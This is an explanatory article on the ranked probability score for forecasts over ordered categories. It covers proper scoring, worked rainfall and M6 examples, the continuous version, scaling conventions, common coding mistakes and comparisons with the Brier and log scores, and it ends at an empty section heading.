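# The ranked probability score: scoring forecasts over ordered outcomes, and when a better score means better decisions

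## Background: forecasts over ordered outcomes and what a score is for

The ranked probability score (RPS) measures how well a forecast did when it assigned probabilities to ordered categories. Suppose a climate service forecasts a 20% chance that next season's rainfall will be below normal, 50% near normal, and 30% above normal. If rainfall turns out to be above normal, the RPS measures how good the forecast was given that outcome.

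The forecast gave the actual outcome a little less than the one-in-three chance implied by the local record, which counts against it. But it put half of its probability on the neighbouring category and only a fifth at the far end of the scale. Only some scores give credit for this, and the RPS is the best known of them.

### Ordered categories and thresholds

A rainfall forecast of this kind is based on a continuous quantity, the number of millimetres that will fall. *On the visualisation, verification and recalibration of ternary probabilistic forecasts* (Jupp, Lowe and colleagues, 2011) describes how forecasters turn this quantity into three categories. The forecasting system, perhaps a set of climate models started from slightly different conditions, gives the probability that the season's rainfall will not exceed each possible amount. Two amounts then divide the scale into three. They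 usually come from the local record, typically 30 years of it or more, and are chosen so that a third of past seasons fell into each category. The probability of staying under the lower amount is the "below normal" figure, the probability of falling between the two is "near normal", and the rest is "above normal". A service could instead divide the scale at the lower and upper quartiles, which makes the middle category twice as likely as either outer one.

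A threshold is the boundary between two adjacent categories, so K categories have K−1 thresholds. The cumulative probability of a category is the probability that the outcome falls in it or in any category below it. In the example, the cumulative probabilities are 20% at the lower threshold and 70% at the upper one. A forecast over ordered categories is therefore a series of yes-or-no forecasts about whether the outcome will stay under each threshold. If the season is wet, the answer is no for both thresholds. The RPS counts each yes as 1 and each no as 0, then adds up the squared gaps between the cumulative probabilities and those answers.

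The probabilities matter as much as the ranking of the categories. Jupp and colleagues point to forecast maps that colour each place by its most likely category. A place where a dry season is forecast with certainty gets the same red as a place where the forecast is almost uninformative, with 34% for dry and 33% for each of the other two categories.

Many outcomes have no order. If the question is which of four candidates will win an election, no wrong answer is closer to the right one than another, and reordering the list of candidates changes nothing. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) distinguishes unordered categories, which are interchangeable labels, from ordered ones, such as bond ratings, which can be ranked but whose differences can't be quantified.

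The RPS assumes slightly more than a ranking. It gives every threshold the same weight, so the penalty for misplaced probability grows in equal steps with the number of categories between it and the outcome. *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013) concludes that the score treats the categories as evenly spaced. That assumption seems harmless for thirds of a rainfall record, but it ought to be checked for bond ratings, where the last step down may be the one into default.

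### Why a score has to be proper

Forecasters who know how they will be scored may adjust their forecasts to score better. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, saw this as a central difficulty. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he described forecasters who either ignore the verification system or let it determine their forecasts, because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather. The second response is usually called hedging. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, define hedging as issuing a probability other than the one the forecaster believes.

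A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected score, calculated from their own beliefs, by reporting those beliefs. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. A proper score therefore gives forecasters no reason to hedge. Even a natural choice of score can fail to be proper.

The natural score is absolute error. For a yes-or-no event such as rain tomorrow, take the distance between the reported probability and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.2 if it rains and 0.8 if it stays dry, and lower is better. Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, work out what a forecaster should do under this rule. Let q be the probability the forecaster believes and p the one the forecaster reports. With probability q it rains and the score is 1 − p; with probability 1 − q it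 stays dry and the score is p. The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = p + q − 2pq,

which is the same as q + p(1 − 2q). For a fixed belief this is a straight line in p. If q is below one half the line slopes upwards and the best report is 0. If q is above one half it slopes downwards and the best report is 1. At exactly one half the line is flat, and the forecaster can write down any number at all.

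So a forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of rain expects to score 0.42 by forecasting 30%, but a better 0.30 by forecasting 0%. Forecasters who try to get the best expected score will issue only zeros and ones, and the public can no longer tell a 45% chance of rain from a 2% chance.

Squaring the error fixes this fault. For a single yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome. For several categories, it is the sum of the squared differences. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) traces it to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper. The table shows the expected score under each rule for a forecaster who believes there is a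 30% chance of rain.

| Reported chance of rain | Absolute error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 30% (the belief) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | infinite |

Under absolute error the honest report loses to both of the lower ones. In the other two columns it has the lowest figure.

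Brier also showed how a forecaster who knows only the long-run frequencies would score. He took ten real forecasts of rain or no rain, from occasions when it rained three times out of ten. They scored 0.19 in his version, which counts rain and no rain separately and so runs from 0 to 2. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, and 20% every time 0.44. A forecaster who can't tell which days are more likely to be wet does best by giving the frequency of rain, and gains nothing by forecasting "no rain" every time just because dry days are more common.

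Jolliffe and Stephenson note that there are infinitely many proper scores, though people have written down only a few explicitly. Choosing among them requires another criterion, and for ordered categories one candidate is whether the score takes the order into account.

### Epstein, Murphy and the ranked probability score

The Brier and log scores both ignore the order of the categories. The opening rainfall forecast gave the three categories 20%, 50% and 30%, and the season turned out wet, so its Brier score is 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.7² = 0.78. If the first two figures are swapped, so that half the probability is on a dry season, the Brier score is still 0.78. The log score doesn't change either, because the wet season still has 30%. A forecast of one third for each category gets a Brier score of 0.67, so by this measure the opening forecast was worse than having no information.

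The RPS reverses that last result. It gives the opening forecast 0.53, the swapped one 0.74, and the forecast of equal thirds 0.56. It penalizes probability placed next to the outcome less than probability placed two categories away, and here the difference is enough to put the opening forecast slightly ahead of equal thirds. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* disputes whether forecasters deserve that credit, arguing that taking account of distance adds nothing to the usual aims of scoring.

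The American meteorologist Edward Epstein introduced the score in 1969, in a short article on probability forecasts of ranked categories, such as four bands of temperature. Existing scores did not account for how near a miss had been. Epstein's version gave 1 to the best possible forecast and 0 to the worst, whereas lower scores are better in the modern version. His score equals 1 minus the ratio of the modern RPS to the number of thresholds, so the opening forecast would have scored 1 − 0.53/2, or about 0.74.

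Epstein, however, started from a person with a decision to make, not from squared gaps. The meteorologist Daniel Wilks, who studied under Epstein's student Allan Murphy, recounts this history in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*. As early as 1962, Epstein asked whether the best forecasting procedure might be the one that best discriminates among the payoffs of the available decisions, not necessarily among kinds of weather. In 1967 Murphy and Epstein argued that one central purpose of checking forecasts is economic, and that the right measure is therefore utility, meaning how much a decision-maker prefers one result to another.

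The simplest decision of this kind has two actions and two weather outcomes, which form a two-by-two table. A grower can pay to protect a crop or leave it unprotected, and frost either comes or does not. Protection costs the same in both cases, while an unprotected crop suffers a loss only if frost comes. According to Wilks, Epstein first extended this table to K rows and K columns, for K categories of weather, and then defined the score by expected utility.

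Wilks adds that this definition made the score strictly proper. A score built from a user's payoff should be at least proper, because a false report can't raise the score the forecaster expects. Suppose the user takes the forecast at face value and picks the action that looks best under it, and the forecaster's score is whatever payoff the user then gets. A forecaster who believes the chance of frost is 40% thinks the user's best action is the one suited to 40%. Reporting 70% instead may leave the action unchanged, which gains the forecaster nothing, or it may lead the user to an action that the forecaster expects to turn out worse.

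A score based on a single user's payoff is proper but not strictly proper, because some false reports leave that user's action unchanged and so do no harm. When the score combines the payoffs of many users, whose costs of protection range from trivial to nearly as large as the loss, any false report leads at least one of them to take the wrong action.

Murphy took up the score immediately, publishing a note in 1969, a comparison with the Brier score in 1970 and a second note in 1971. Papers that use the RPS today often cite the 1971 note alongside Epstein's article. The score is used mainly in seasonal and sub-seasonal climate forecasting, in football and other sports, and in finance. In climate forecasting, *Deep learning for post-processing global probabilistic forecasts on sub-seasonal time scales* (2023) uses it to compare three-category forecasts with a forecast that gives each category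 a probability of one third. In sports, *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) describes the RPS as the conventional measure. In finance, the M6 forecasting competition used it to score forecasts of which fifth an asset would fall in when assets were ranked by return.

### Three senses of a good forecast

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three things people may mean when they call a forecast good. Consistency is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is the match between forecasts and the events that follow. Value is the benefit, financial or otherwise, that decision-makers get from using the forecasts.

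A forecast can do well on one of the three and badly on another. A forecaster may sincerely believe in a 90% chance of rain, say so each time, and see rain on only half of those days. Those forecasts are consistent but poor. A second forecaster who also believes 90%, but distrusts that belief and reports 60%, is inconsistent but closer to the observed frequency. Consistency is also hard to check from outside, because an archive holds forecasters' reports but not their beliefs. Brooks and Doswell (1996), who used Murphy's scheme to situate their own evaluation of forecasts, said they could not comment on consistency.

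A proper score links consistency to quality, because a forecaster must be consistent to get the best expected score for quality. Brier wanted a score that did this, and for probability forecasts he largely succeeded. Value, however, depends on what somebody does with the forecast. Wilks quotes Murphy's later remark that forecasts have no intrinsic economic value and acquire it only by influencing behaviour. If every forecast in a series leads a user to the action they would have taken anyway, the series is worth nothing to that user, whatever its score.

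Suppose a reservoir manager releases water early whenever the forecast chance of an above-normal season exceeds 60%. Before one wet season, a new model raises the forecast from the old model's 30% to 45%. The squared error at the upper threshold falls from 0.49 to 0.30, but the manager's decision doesn't change because both forecasts are below 60%. Before another wet season, the new model raises the forecast from 58% to 62%. The squared error falls by less, from 0.18 to 0.14, but the manager now releases water early.

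A long series of forecasts is not enough to average out these difficulties. Murphy reviewed studies that had found the relation between forecast quality and value to be inherently nonlinear. Murphy also warned that the relation may not be monotonic unless the analyst accounts for the many aspects of quality, so forecasts can improve on a single measure of quality while some user gains less from them. Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, concluded that an analyst who wants to find the benefit to a particular user should write down the decisions that user can take and the utility of each possible outcome, and should expect the answer to hold for that user only.

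When does a lower RPS mean that the person acting on the forecasts does better? Brier raised the underlying concern before the RPS existed, opening his 1950 paper with the complaint that the forecasts a scoring system ranks best may not be the most useful ones. Epstein responded by building a user's payoff into the RPS from the start, so a lower score has a definite meaning for users whose decisions resemble the ones he assumed. A fund manager or a reservoir manager may face quite different decisions, and has to find out how far that meaning applies to them.

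## Computing the score, with worked numbers

In the M6 competition, entrants forecast how 100 assets would rank by return over the next four weeks. For each asset they gave five probabilities, one for each fifth of the ranking, from category 1 (the worst) to category 5 (the best). In *The M6 forecasting competition*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) illustrate the format with an invented entry for ABBV, the shares of the drugmaker AbbVie, with probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. This entrant expects the shares to do fairly well.

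### One forecast, step by step

The cumulative probabilities at the four thresholds are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. A fifth would always be 1 for both the forecast and the outcome, so it would add nothing to the score. The table compares each probability with the outcome, coded as 1 if the outcome was under the threshold and 0 otherwise, and adds up the squared differences.

| | Threshold 1/2 | Threshold 2/3 | Threshold 3/4 | Threshold 4/5 | Sum |
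|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative forecast | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | |
| What happened, if category 4 occurs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Squared gap | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.04 | **0.14** |
| What happened, if category 1 occurs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Squared gap | 1 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.04 | **2.34** |

In symbols, let Pₖ be the forecast's cumulative probability at threshold k, and let Oₖ be what happened there, 1 or 0. With K categories,

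RPS = Σ (Pₖ − Oₖ)², summed over the thresholds k = 1, …, K − 1.

Each term is the one-term Brier score for the yes-or-no question at that threshold, so the RPS is a sum of Brier scores. Looking at the terms separately often helps to show where a forecast went wrong. If AbbVie lands in the worst fifth, 1.00 of the 2.34 comes from the first threshold, because the entrant gave that outcome zero probability. No single threshold can add more than 1.00, whereas the log score for this forecast would be infinite.

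With two categories there is only one threshold, so the RPS equals the Brier score for either outcome. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* forecasts games that end in a win or a loss, so its scores are both RPS and Brier scores. A forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

### Why an honest report scores best

Take one threshold. Let F be the true probability that the outcome stays under it, or the probability the forecaster believes, and let P be the probability the forecaster reports. With probability F the squared gap is (1 − P)², and with probability 1 − F it is P². The expected score at this threshold is

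F(1 − P)² + (1 − F)P² = F − 2FP + P² = F(1 − F) + (P − F)².

The first part, F(1 − F), doesn't contain P, so the forecaster's report can't change it. It is largest when F is one half and zero when the outcome is certain. The second part is the squared error of the report, which is zero only when P equals F.

Adding over the thresholds gives the same split for the whole RPS. An honest forecast makes every squared error zero. Any other forecast has a positive squared error at some threshold, because two forecasts with the same cumulative probabilities must also have the same category probabilities. The RPS is therefore strictly proper.

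Suppose the AbbVie entrant believes the sample forecast. If the entrant reports it, the expected score is just the unavoidable part, 0 + 0.09 + 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.46. If the entrant plays safe and submits the uniform forecast, 0.2 for every category, the cumulative probabilities become 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The squared errors then add 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0 = 0.22, which raises the expected score to 0.68.

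The penalty is the same when the roles are reversed. If AbbVie is really equally likely to land in any fifth, the uniform forecast has an expected score of 0.80 and the sample forecast one of 1.02. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* shows that this symmetry holds for a family of scores that includes the RPS but not the log score. False confidence therefore worsens an M6 entrant's expected score exactly as much as withholding a real insight of the same size.

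### The score as a distance

A second formula gives the same number and explains more directly why near misses are cheap. Let y be the number of the category that occurred, and let X and X′ be two independent draws from the forecast. Then

RPS = (expected distance from X to y) − ½ (expected distance from X to X′).

The distance between two categories is the difference between their numbers, so categories 2 and 4 are 2 apart. If AbbVie lands in category 4, the sample forecast's expected distance to the outcome is 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Half the expected distance between two draws from the forecast is 0.46, so the score is 0.6 − 0.46 = 0.14, as before. If AbbVie lands in category 1, the expected distance to the outcome is 2.8 and the score is 2.8 − 0.46 = 2.34.

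The proof again takes one threshold at a time. The distance between two categories is the number of thresholds that separate them. A draw from the forecast falls on the other side of threshold k from the outcome with probability |Pₖ − Oₖ|. Two draws fall on opposite sides with probability 2Pₖ(1 − Pₖ), and half of that is Pₖ(1 − Pₖ). What remains to check is that

(Pₖ − Oₖ)² = |Pₖ − Oₖ| − Pₖ(1 − Pₖ),

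which is true both when Oₖ is 0 and when it is 1.

The first term on the right is the absolute error, which rewards false certainty when used alone. An entrant who believed the sample forecast and was scored only on distance would expect a score of 0.92 for reporting it honestly and 0.6 for putting everything on category 4. Subtracting half the expected distance between two draws from the forecast credits the honest report for its spread and lowers its expected score to 0.46. The forecast that is certain of category 4 has no spread, so its score stays at 0.6. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi, 2026) extends this correction to outcomes that form a network instead of a line, such as the possible sources of an epidemic, and shows that several distance measures commonly used for such outcomes are improper.

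As printed in *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables*, Epstein's original formula has a separate term for the expected distance to the outcome.

### From categories to a continuous quantity

A service may forecast the rainfall itself, in millimetres, and not only its category. Every possible amount x is then a threshold, and the sum becomes an integral:

CRPS = ∫ (P(x) − O(x))² dx,

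where P(x) is the forecast probability of at most x millimetres, and O(x) is 1 if the season brought at most x and 0 otherwise. This is the continuous ranked probability score. The distance formula carries over unchanged, with distances now in millimetres. As Gneiting and Raftery point out, the score therefore has the same unit as the observations, and for a forecast that names a single amount it is just the absolute error.

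The score has a closed formula for normal distributions. For a forecast with a mean of 200 mm and a standard deviation of 50 mm, the score is 11.7 mm if exactly 200 mm falls and 30.1 mm if 250 mm falls. A single-number forecast of 200 mm scores 0 mm and 50 mm in those two cases. If the amounts that fall follow this normal distribution, the normal forecast averages 28.2 mm in the long run and the single-number forecast averages 39.9 mm.

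The RPS multiplied by the category width approaches the CRPS as the categories become narrower. With thresholds every 10 mm, ten times the RPS is roughly the CRPS in millimetres. If the categories are instead thirds or fifths of the local record, the thresholds are closer together where rainfall amounts are common. Dividing the record into a growing number of equal shares therefore leads to a CRPS that gives more weight to common amounts than to rare ones. M6's fifths likewise depend on an asset's rank among the others, so an asset that only just makes the top fifth counts the same as one that doubles in price.

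The continuous version of the F(1 − F) split in Gneiting and Raftery's 2004 report has a slip. Its last term contains the forecast's cumulative probabilities, where the algebra requires the true ones.

### The uniform forecast, and why middle outcomes flatter it

The uniform forecast was M6's benchmark. The table gives its score for each outcome, next to the sample forecast's.

| Category that occurs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean, if all are equally likely |
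|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform forecast | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| Sample forecast | 2.34 | 1.34 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 1.02 |

The uniform forecast contains no information about AbbVie, yet its score varies by a factor of three depending on which category occurs. None of its probability is more than two categories away from the middle category, but some is four away from an end category. A vague forecast therefore scores better when the middle category occurs. In the category 3 column, the sample forecast scores worse than the uniform one, although both gave that category a probability of 0.2.

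A single score therefore means little unless the reader knows which category occurred, and a fair comparison uses the benchmark's score for the same outcomes. In M6, each fifth contained exactly 20 assets by design, so apart from ties the uniform forecast averaged 0.80 every month, whatever the markets did. Less balanced outcomes can change that average considerably. For example, it falls to 0.65 if half of the outcomes are in the middle category and the rest are spread evenly over the other four.

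Middle categories also have an advantage when a forecast names just one category. The RPS is then the number of categories the forecast missed by. With five equally likely categories, always naming category 3 gives an average score of 1.2, while always naming category 1 gives 2.0. Kubo, Den and Ishii (2017), in *Verification of operational solar flare forecast Case of Regional Warning Center Japan*, considered the RPS for a centre that names one of four flare classes each day. They decided against it because forecasters with no skill would get different scores depending on which class they always named.

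Galdran (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*, regards the score's preference for balanced forecasts as a defect. In his example, the middle of three categories occurs. A forecast of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 scores 0.18 as a plain sum, while a forecast of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 scores a worse 0.205, although it gave the outcome more probability. His replacement squares the average absolute gap over the thresholds, which ranks the second forecast as better. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) repeats the objection and lists the replacement.

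The replacement creates a worse problem than the one it was meant to fix, because it is not proper. A forecaster who believes the probabilities are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 expects a score of 0.186 from reporting them, but a better score of 0.150 from claiming to be certain of the middle category. In Galdran's tests on heart and retina images, the replacement did slightly better than the RPS at picking out badly graded cases, so it may be useful for that, but it shouldn't be used to choose between forecasters. The original complaint about the RPS is also based on only one outcome. If the lowest category occurs, the lopsided forecast scores 0.305 and the balanced one 0.58, and if the highest occurs, they score 1.105 and 0.58. Averaged over the outcomes, the RPS gives a better score to whichever forecast is closer to the true probabilities at the thresholds.

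### Three scales for one score

Authors and software packages scale the sum differently. Some leave it unscaled, some divide it by K − 1, the number of thresholds, and some, including M6, divide it by K, the number of categories.

| Convention | Uniform forecast, mean | Sample forecast, category 4 occurs | Worst possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.80 | 0.14 | 4 |
| Sum divided by K − 1 | 0.20 | 0.035 | 1 |
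| Sum divided by K | 0.16 | 0.028 | 0.8 |

The choice of scale doesn't change the ranking of forecasters who all use the same five categories, but it does affect comparisons between scores from different sources. A score of 0.18 is worse than the uniform forecast's average on M6's scale and better than it on the K − 1 scale. A score of 0.8 is the uniform forecast's average when the score is a plain sum, but it is the worst possible score in M6. For two categories, M6's convention would give half the usual Brier score.

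Software definitions of the score have also changed. The current manual for the Python library xskillscore defines it as a plain sum, but an older edition divided that sum by the number of categories. Rerunning an old analysis after an update could therefore make every score several times larger, even though the forecasts had not changed. climpred, a library for checking climate forecasts, carried a warning that one release of xskillscore wrongly limited the score to the range from 0 to 1.

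Dividing by K − 1 fixes the range at 0 to 1, but the score still depends on the number of categories. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) describes the division as making the score independent of the number of classes. However, if all K categories are equally likely, the uniform forecast's mean score is (K² − 1)/(6K) as a plain sum and (K + 1)/(6K) after dividing by K − 1. That is 0.25 for two categories, 0.22 for three, 0.20 for five and 0.18 for ten. A service that always issues the uniform forecast will therefore see its score improve when it moves from three categories to ten, with no gain in skill.

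### Other mistakes in code and data

The sample forecast is a convenient test for new code. The plain sum should be 0.14 if category 4 occurs and 2.34 if category 1 occurs, and the common mistakes give different values.

One of them is to square too early. Each cumulative probability is a sum, and the square applies to the gap between cumulative totals, not to each category's gap. Squaring each category's gap first and accumulating afterwards gives 0.36 instead of 0.14. It can also penalize a near miss more than a far one. With three categories, if category 1 occurs, a forecast that is certain of category 2 scores 3 and one that is certain of category 3 scores 2, when the correct scores are 1 and 2. The faulty formula is still a proper score, so checking whether honest forecasts do best won't reveal the error.

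It is also easy to mistake whether a higher or lower score is better. On Epstein's scale, where 1 is best, the two test scores become 0.965 and 0.415. Gneiting and Raftery put a minus sign in front of the CRPS, so that higher is better and a perfect forecast gets 0. A perfect forecast also gets 0 under the usual sign, so a better way to check which convention a program follows is to compare its scores for a good forecast and a bad one. Mistaking the direction does most damage in automatic model fitting, where a program set to minimise a higher-is-better score will search for the worst forecasts.

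The categories must be in the right order, but the formula produces a score for any order, so a mistake is easy to miss. *rps_probs*, a function for the statistics language R, requires outcomes numbered from 1 for the smallest to K for the largest. Reversing both the forecasts and the outcomes leaves the score unchanged, since distances stay the same, but reversing only one of them gives a wrong score. An entrant who took category 1 to be M6's best fifth would score 1.34 instead of 0.14. This mistake is easy to make, as Makridakis and colleagues number the categories from the bottom but count places from the top when explaining ties.

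Alphabetical sorting is harder to spot. It puts "above normal" first, "below normal" second and "near normal" last. The earlier rainfall forecast of 20%, 50% and 30% then scores 0.74 in a wet season instead of 0.53, and falls behind a forecast of equal thirds. In football, alphabetical order is away win, draw, home win, which is a correct order, so code tested only on football will pass but score rainfall forecasts incorrectly.

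### Ties and outcomes on a threshold

When assets in M6 had the same return at the edge of a category, the organisers gave each a fractional outcome. In their example, four assets tie for 18th place and so occupy places 18 to 21. Three of those places belong to the top fifth and one to the next, so each asset counts as 0.75 in category 5 and 0.25 in category 4.

The cumulative outcomes are then 0, 0, 0 and 0.25, and the sample forecast scores 0 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.3025 = 0.4025. If an organiser drew lots for the places instead, the forecast would score 0.74 with probability 0.75 and 0.14 with probability 0.25, for an average of 0.59. That average is higher than the fractional score by 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and this difference is the same for every forecast. The fractional rule therefore gives no forecast an advantage, and it removes the randomness of drawing lots. However, one such four-way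 tie lowers the uniform forecast's average over 100 assets by 0.0015 on M6's scale, so anyone comparing small margins should calculate the benchmark from the actual outcomes and not assume 0.16.

For a measured quantity, the equivalent problem is an observation that falls exactly on a threshold. The older xskillscore manual puts it in the upper category. The usual definition of cumulative probability, the chance of at most x, puts it in the lower one. Either rule works if it is applied to both forecasts and outcomes. A mismatch matters most when many observations share one value, such as zero rainfall.

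### Merging and splitting categories

Analysts sometimes merge categories because one has few cases, or split one to see more detail. Merging two neighbouring categories removes the threshold between them and its term from the score, which can change which forecast does better. Suppose AbbVie falls in category 3. The sample forecast's four terms are 0, 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, and the uniform forecast's are 0.04, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. With five categories, the uniform forecast does better, scoring 0.40 against 0.54. If the analyst merges categories 3 and 4, the third term drops out and the sample forecast does better, scoring 0.05 against 0.24.

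Splitting a category adds a threshold, which gives that part of the scale more weight in the score. If an analyst splits M6's top fifth into two tenths, two of the five thresholds concern the best-performing assets, so skill at picking winners counts for more than before, whether or not anyone intended it.

Anyone who wants some thresholds to count for more can multiply each squared gap by a chosen weight before adding. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the manual for the Python package scoringrules, describes this extension for both the RPS and the CRPS. The proof that honest reporting gives the best expected score treats each threshold separately, so it still holds for any positive weights fixed in advance. If a weight is zero, the score is still proper but not strictly proper, because the forecaster can change the cumulative probability at that threshold without affecting the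 score, as long as the cumulative probabilities stay in order.

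## Choosing between the RPS, the Brier score and the log score

The RPS, the Brier score and the log score are all strictly proper, but they can rank two forecasters differently. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives an example from a World Cup prediction contest, using an imaginary match in which Brazil beat Ghana. One entrant had given Brazil a 50% chance of winning, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing. Another had given 55%, 45% and 0%.

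The 50% entrant has the better Brier score, 0.38 against 0.405, despite giving the actual result a lower probability. The 55% entrant has the better log score, 0.60 against 0.69, and the better RPS, 0.20 against 0.29. The RPS is better largely because that entrant put all the remaining probability on a draw, one step away from a win.

The table compares the three scores for K ordered categories, where K is at least three.

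| | RPS | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the order of the categories matter? | Yes | No | No |
| Which probabilities affect the score? | All of them | All of them | Only the one given to the outcome |
| Worst possible score for one forecast | K − 1 | 2 | Infinite |
| What a gap between two long-run averages measures | Squared error at the thresholds | Squared error over the categories | Relative probability given to what happened |

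### Scoring only the probability of what happened

A score is local if it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The log score is local, while the Brier score and the RPS are not. MacKay thinks it rather unfair that a Brier score depends on how an entrant divided the remaining probability between two results that didn't happen. Edward Wheatcroft argues similarly in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2021) that we learn little or nothing from a home win about how likely a draw or an away win had been.

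For three or more categories, the log score is essentially the only score that is both local and strictly proper. To see why, let s(q) be the score when the forecaster gave the outcome probability q, and let s′(q) be its slope. A forecaster who believes q₁, q₂ and q₃ considers moving a tiny amount of probability from category 1 to category 2. The expected score changes by that amount times

q₂s′(q₂) − q₁s′(q₁).

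If honesty is best, this change must be zero, so q·s′(q) has the same value for both categories. The same argument covers category 3. Now keep q₁ fixed and change how the rest is divided between the other two. The value of q₁s′(q₁) doesn't move, so q₂s′(q₂) can't move either, whatever q₂ is. It follows that q·s′(q) is a constant, −c, and therefore

s(q) = −c log q, plus a constant.

With two categories, q₁ determines q₂, so the argument fails and other local scores exist, including the one-term Brier score. *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (2022) attributes the uniqueness result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill, who assumed, as this derivation does, that the score is differentiable. The article shows that the result holds without that assumption.

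Locality is harder to defend when the categories are ordered. A home win tells us both that the home side won and that it avoided defeat. If one forecaster gave the home side a 90% chance of avoiding defeat and another gave it 80%, we can check both forecasts against the result. The RPS scores the probabilities of winning and of avoiding defeat, so it does more than score the probabilities of outcomes that didn't happen.

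Specialists have disagreed for decades about which score to use. As Wheatcroft recounts, Murphy recommended in 1970 that evaluators use the RPS at least alongside the Brier score when the categories are ordered. Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability in a small interval around the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions.

### Zeros and very small probabilities

The 55% entrant gave Ghana no chance of winning. If Ghana had won, that forecast would have scored 1.30 on the RPS, 1.51 on the Brier score and infinity on the log score. The entrant's average log score would then have stayed infinite, however good the later forecasts were. MacKay points out that an infinite penalty is sometimes accurate, since a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong result is bankrupt. It is less appropriate when a program produced the zero by counting simulations. If none of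 20 simulated seasons is dry, a dry season may be unlikely, but it is still possible.

Some users of the log score count a 0% forecast as 1% and a 100% forecast as 99%, a practice that the sports forecasting blog Matter of Stats criticises as ad hoc. The replacement value sets the penalty. If the event happens, a 0% forecast scores 4.6 when counted as 1% and 6.9 when counted as 0.1%. With one such forecast among 50, that choice changes the average by 0.046, which may be more than the gap between two good forecasters. Announcing a minimum probability before anyone submits is better, because forecasters then choose their own figures.

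The scores also differ in how they penalize errors at small probabilities, even when no forecast probability is zero. If a forecast for a yes-or-no event misses the true probability p by a small amount, the expected Brier penalty is the square of the miss, whatever p is. The expected log penalty is roughly the square of the miss divided by 2p(1 − p), so the penalty for the same small miss is about 13 times as large at 2% as at 50%.

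The RPS is a sum of Brier terms, so at each threshold it penalizes an error of a given size equally, whether the true probability is near 0 or near one half. If the true chance of a disastrous bottom category is 2%, reporting 0.2% adds only 0.0003 to the expected RPS at that threshold. The same error adds 0.028 to the expected log penalty for the yes-or-no forecast of that category. Someone who mainly cares about a rare outer category should therefore not rely on the RPS alone.

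The log score's severity is a disadvantage when the outcome data contain mistakes. *Scaling and Measurement Error Sensitivity of Scoring Rules for Distribution Forecasts* (2019) finds that gross measurement errors affect log score rankings more than rankings by the CRPS, the continuous version of the RPS. The same concern applies to forecasts over categories. If a clerk records an away win as a home win, a forecast's RPS can change by at most 2, but its log score can change without limit.

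### What a difference between two scores means

With logarithms to base 2, if one forecaster's average log score is better than another's by d, the first gave the outcomes that occurred 2^d times as much probability, as a geometric average. A difference of 0.05, for example, means about 3.5% more probability. For a bettor who stakes optimally, the difference between the bettor's average log score and the bookmaker's is also the growth rate of the bettor's wealth.

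Wheatcroft knows of no comparably useful interpretation of the RPS or the Brier score. In *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Du (2021) reaches a similar view and recommends that evaluators always include the log score.

The expected RPS is the sum of an unavoidable part and the squared errors at the thresholds. If one forecaster's long-run RPS is 0.01 lower than another's, those squared errors therefore add up to 0.01 less. Converting that difference into money requires knowing how people use the forecasts.

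The log score also gives the same total whether a forecast comes in one step or in stages. Suppose a forecaster gives the home side a 90% chance of avoiding defeat, and a 63.3% chance of winning if it does. Together these imply a 57% chance of a home win. If the home side wins, the log scores of the two stages add up to the log score of the single 57% forecast.

Du also objects that, with scores that are not local, rescaling the forecast quantity can change which forecast does better. Suppose two services forecast 60 mm and 150 mm of rain, and 100 mm falls. The CRPS of a single-number forecast is its absolute error, so 60 mm does better, with an error of 40 mm against 50 mm. If the services use the natural logarithm of rainfall instead, the errors are 0.51 and 0.41, and 150 mm does better. For forecasts that spread probability over a range, the difference between two log scores is the same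 on either scale. The objection doesn't apply to the RPS when the categories are fixed in advance, because rescaling leaves every season in the same category.

### Five invented football matches

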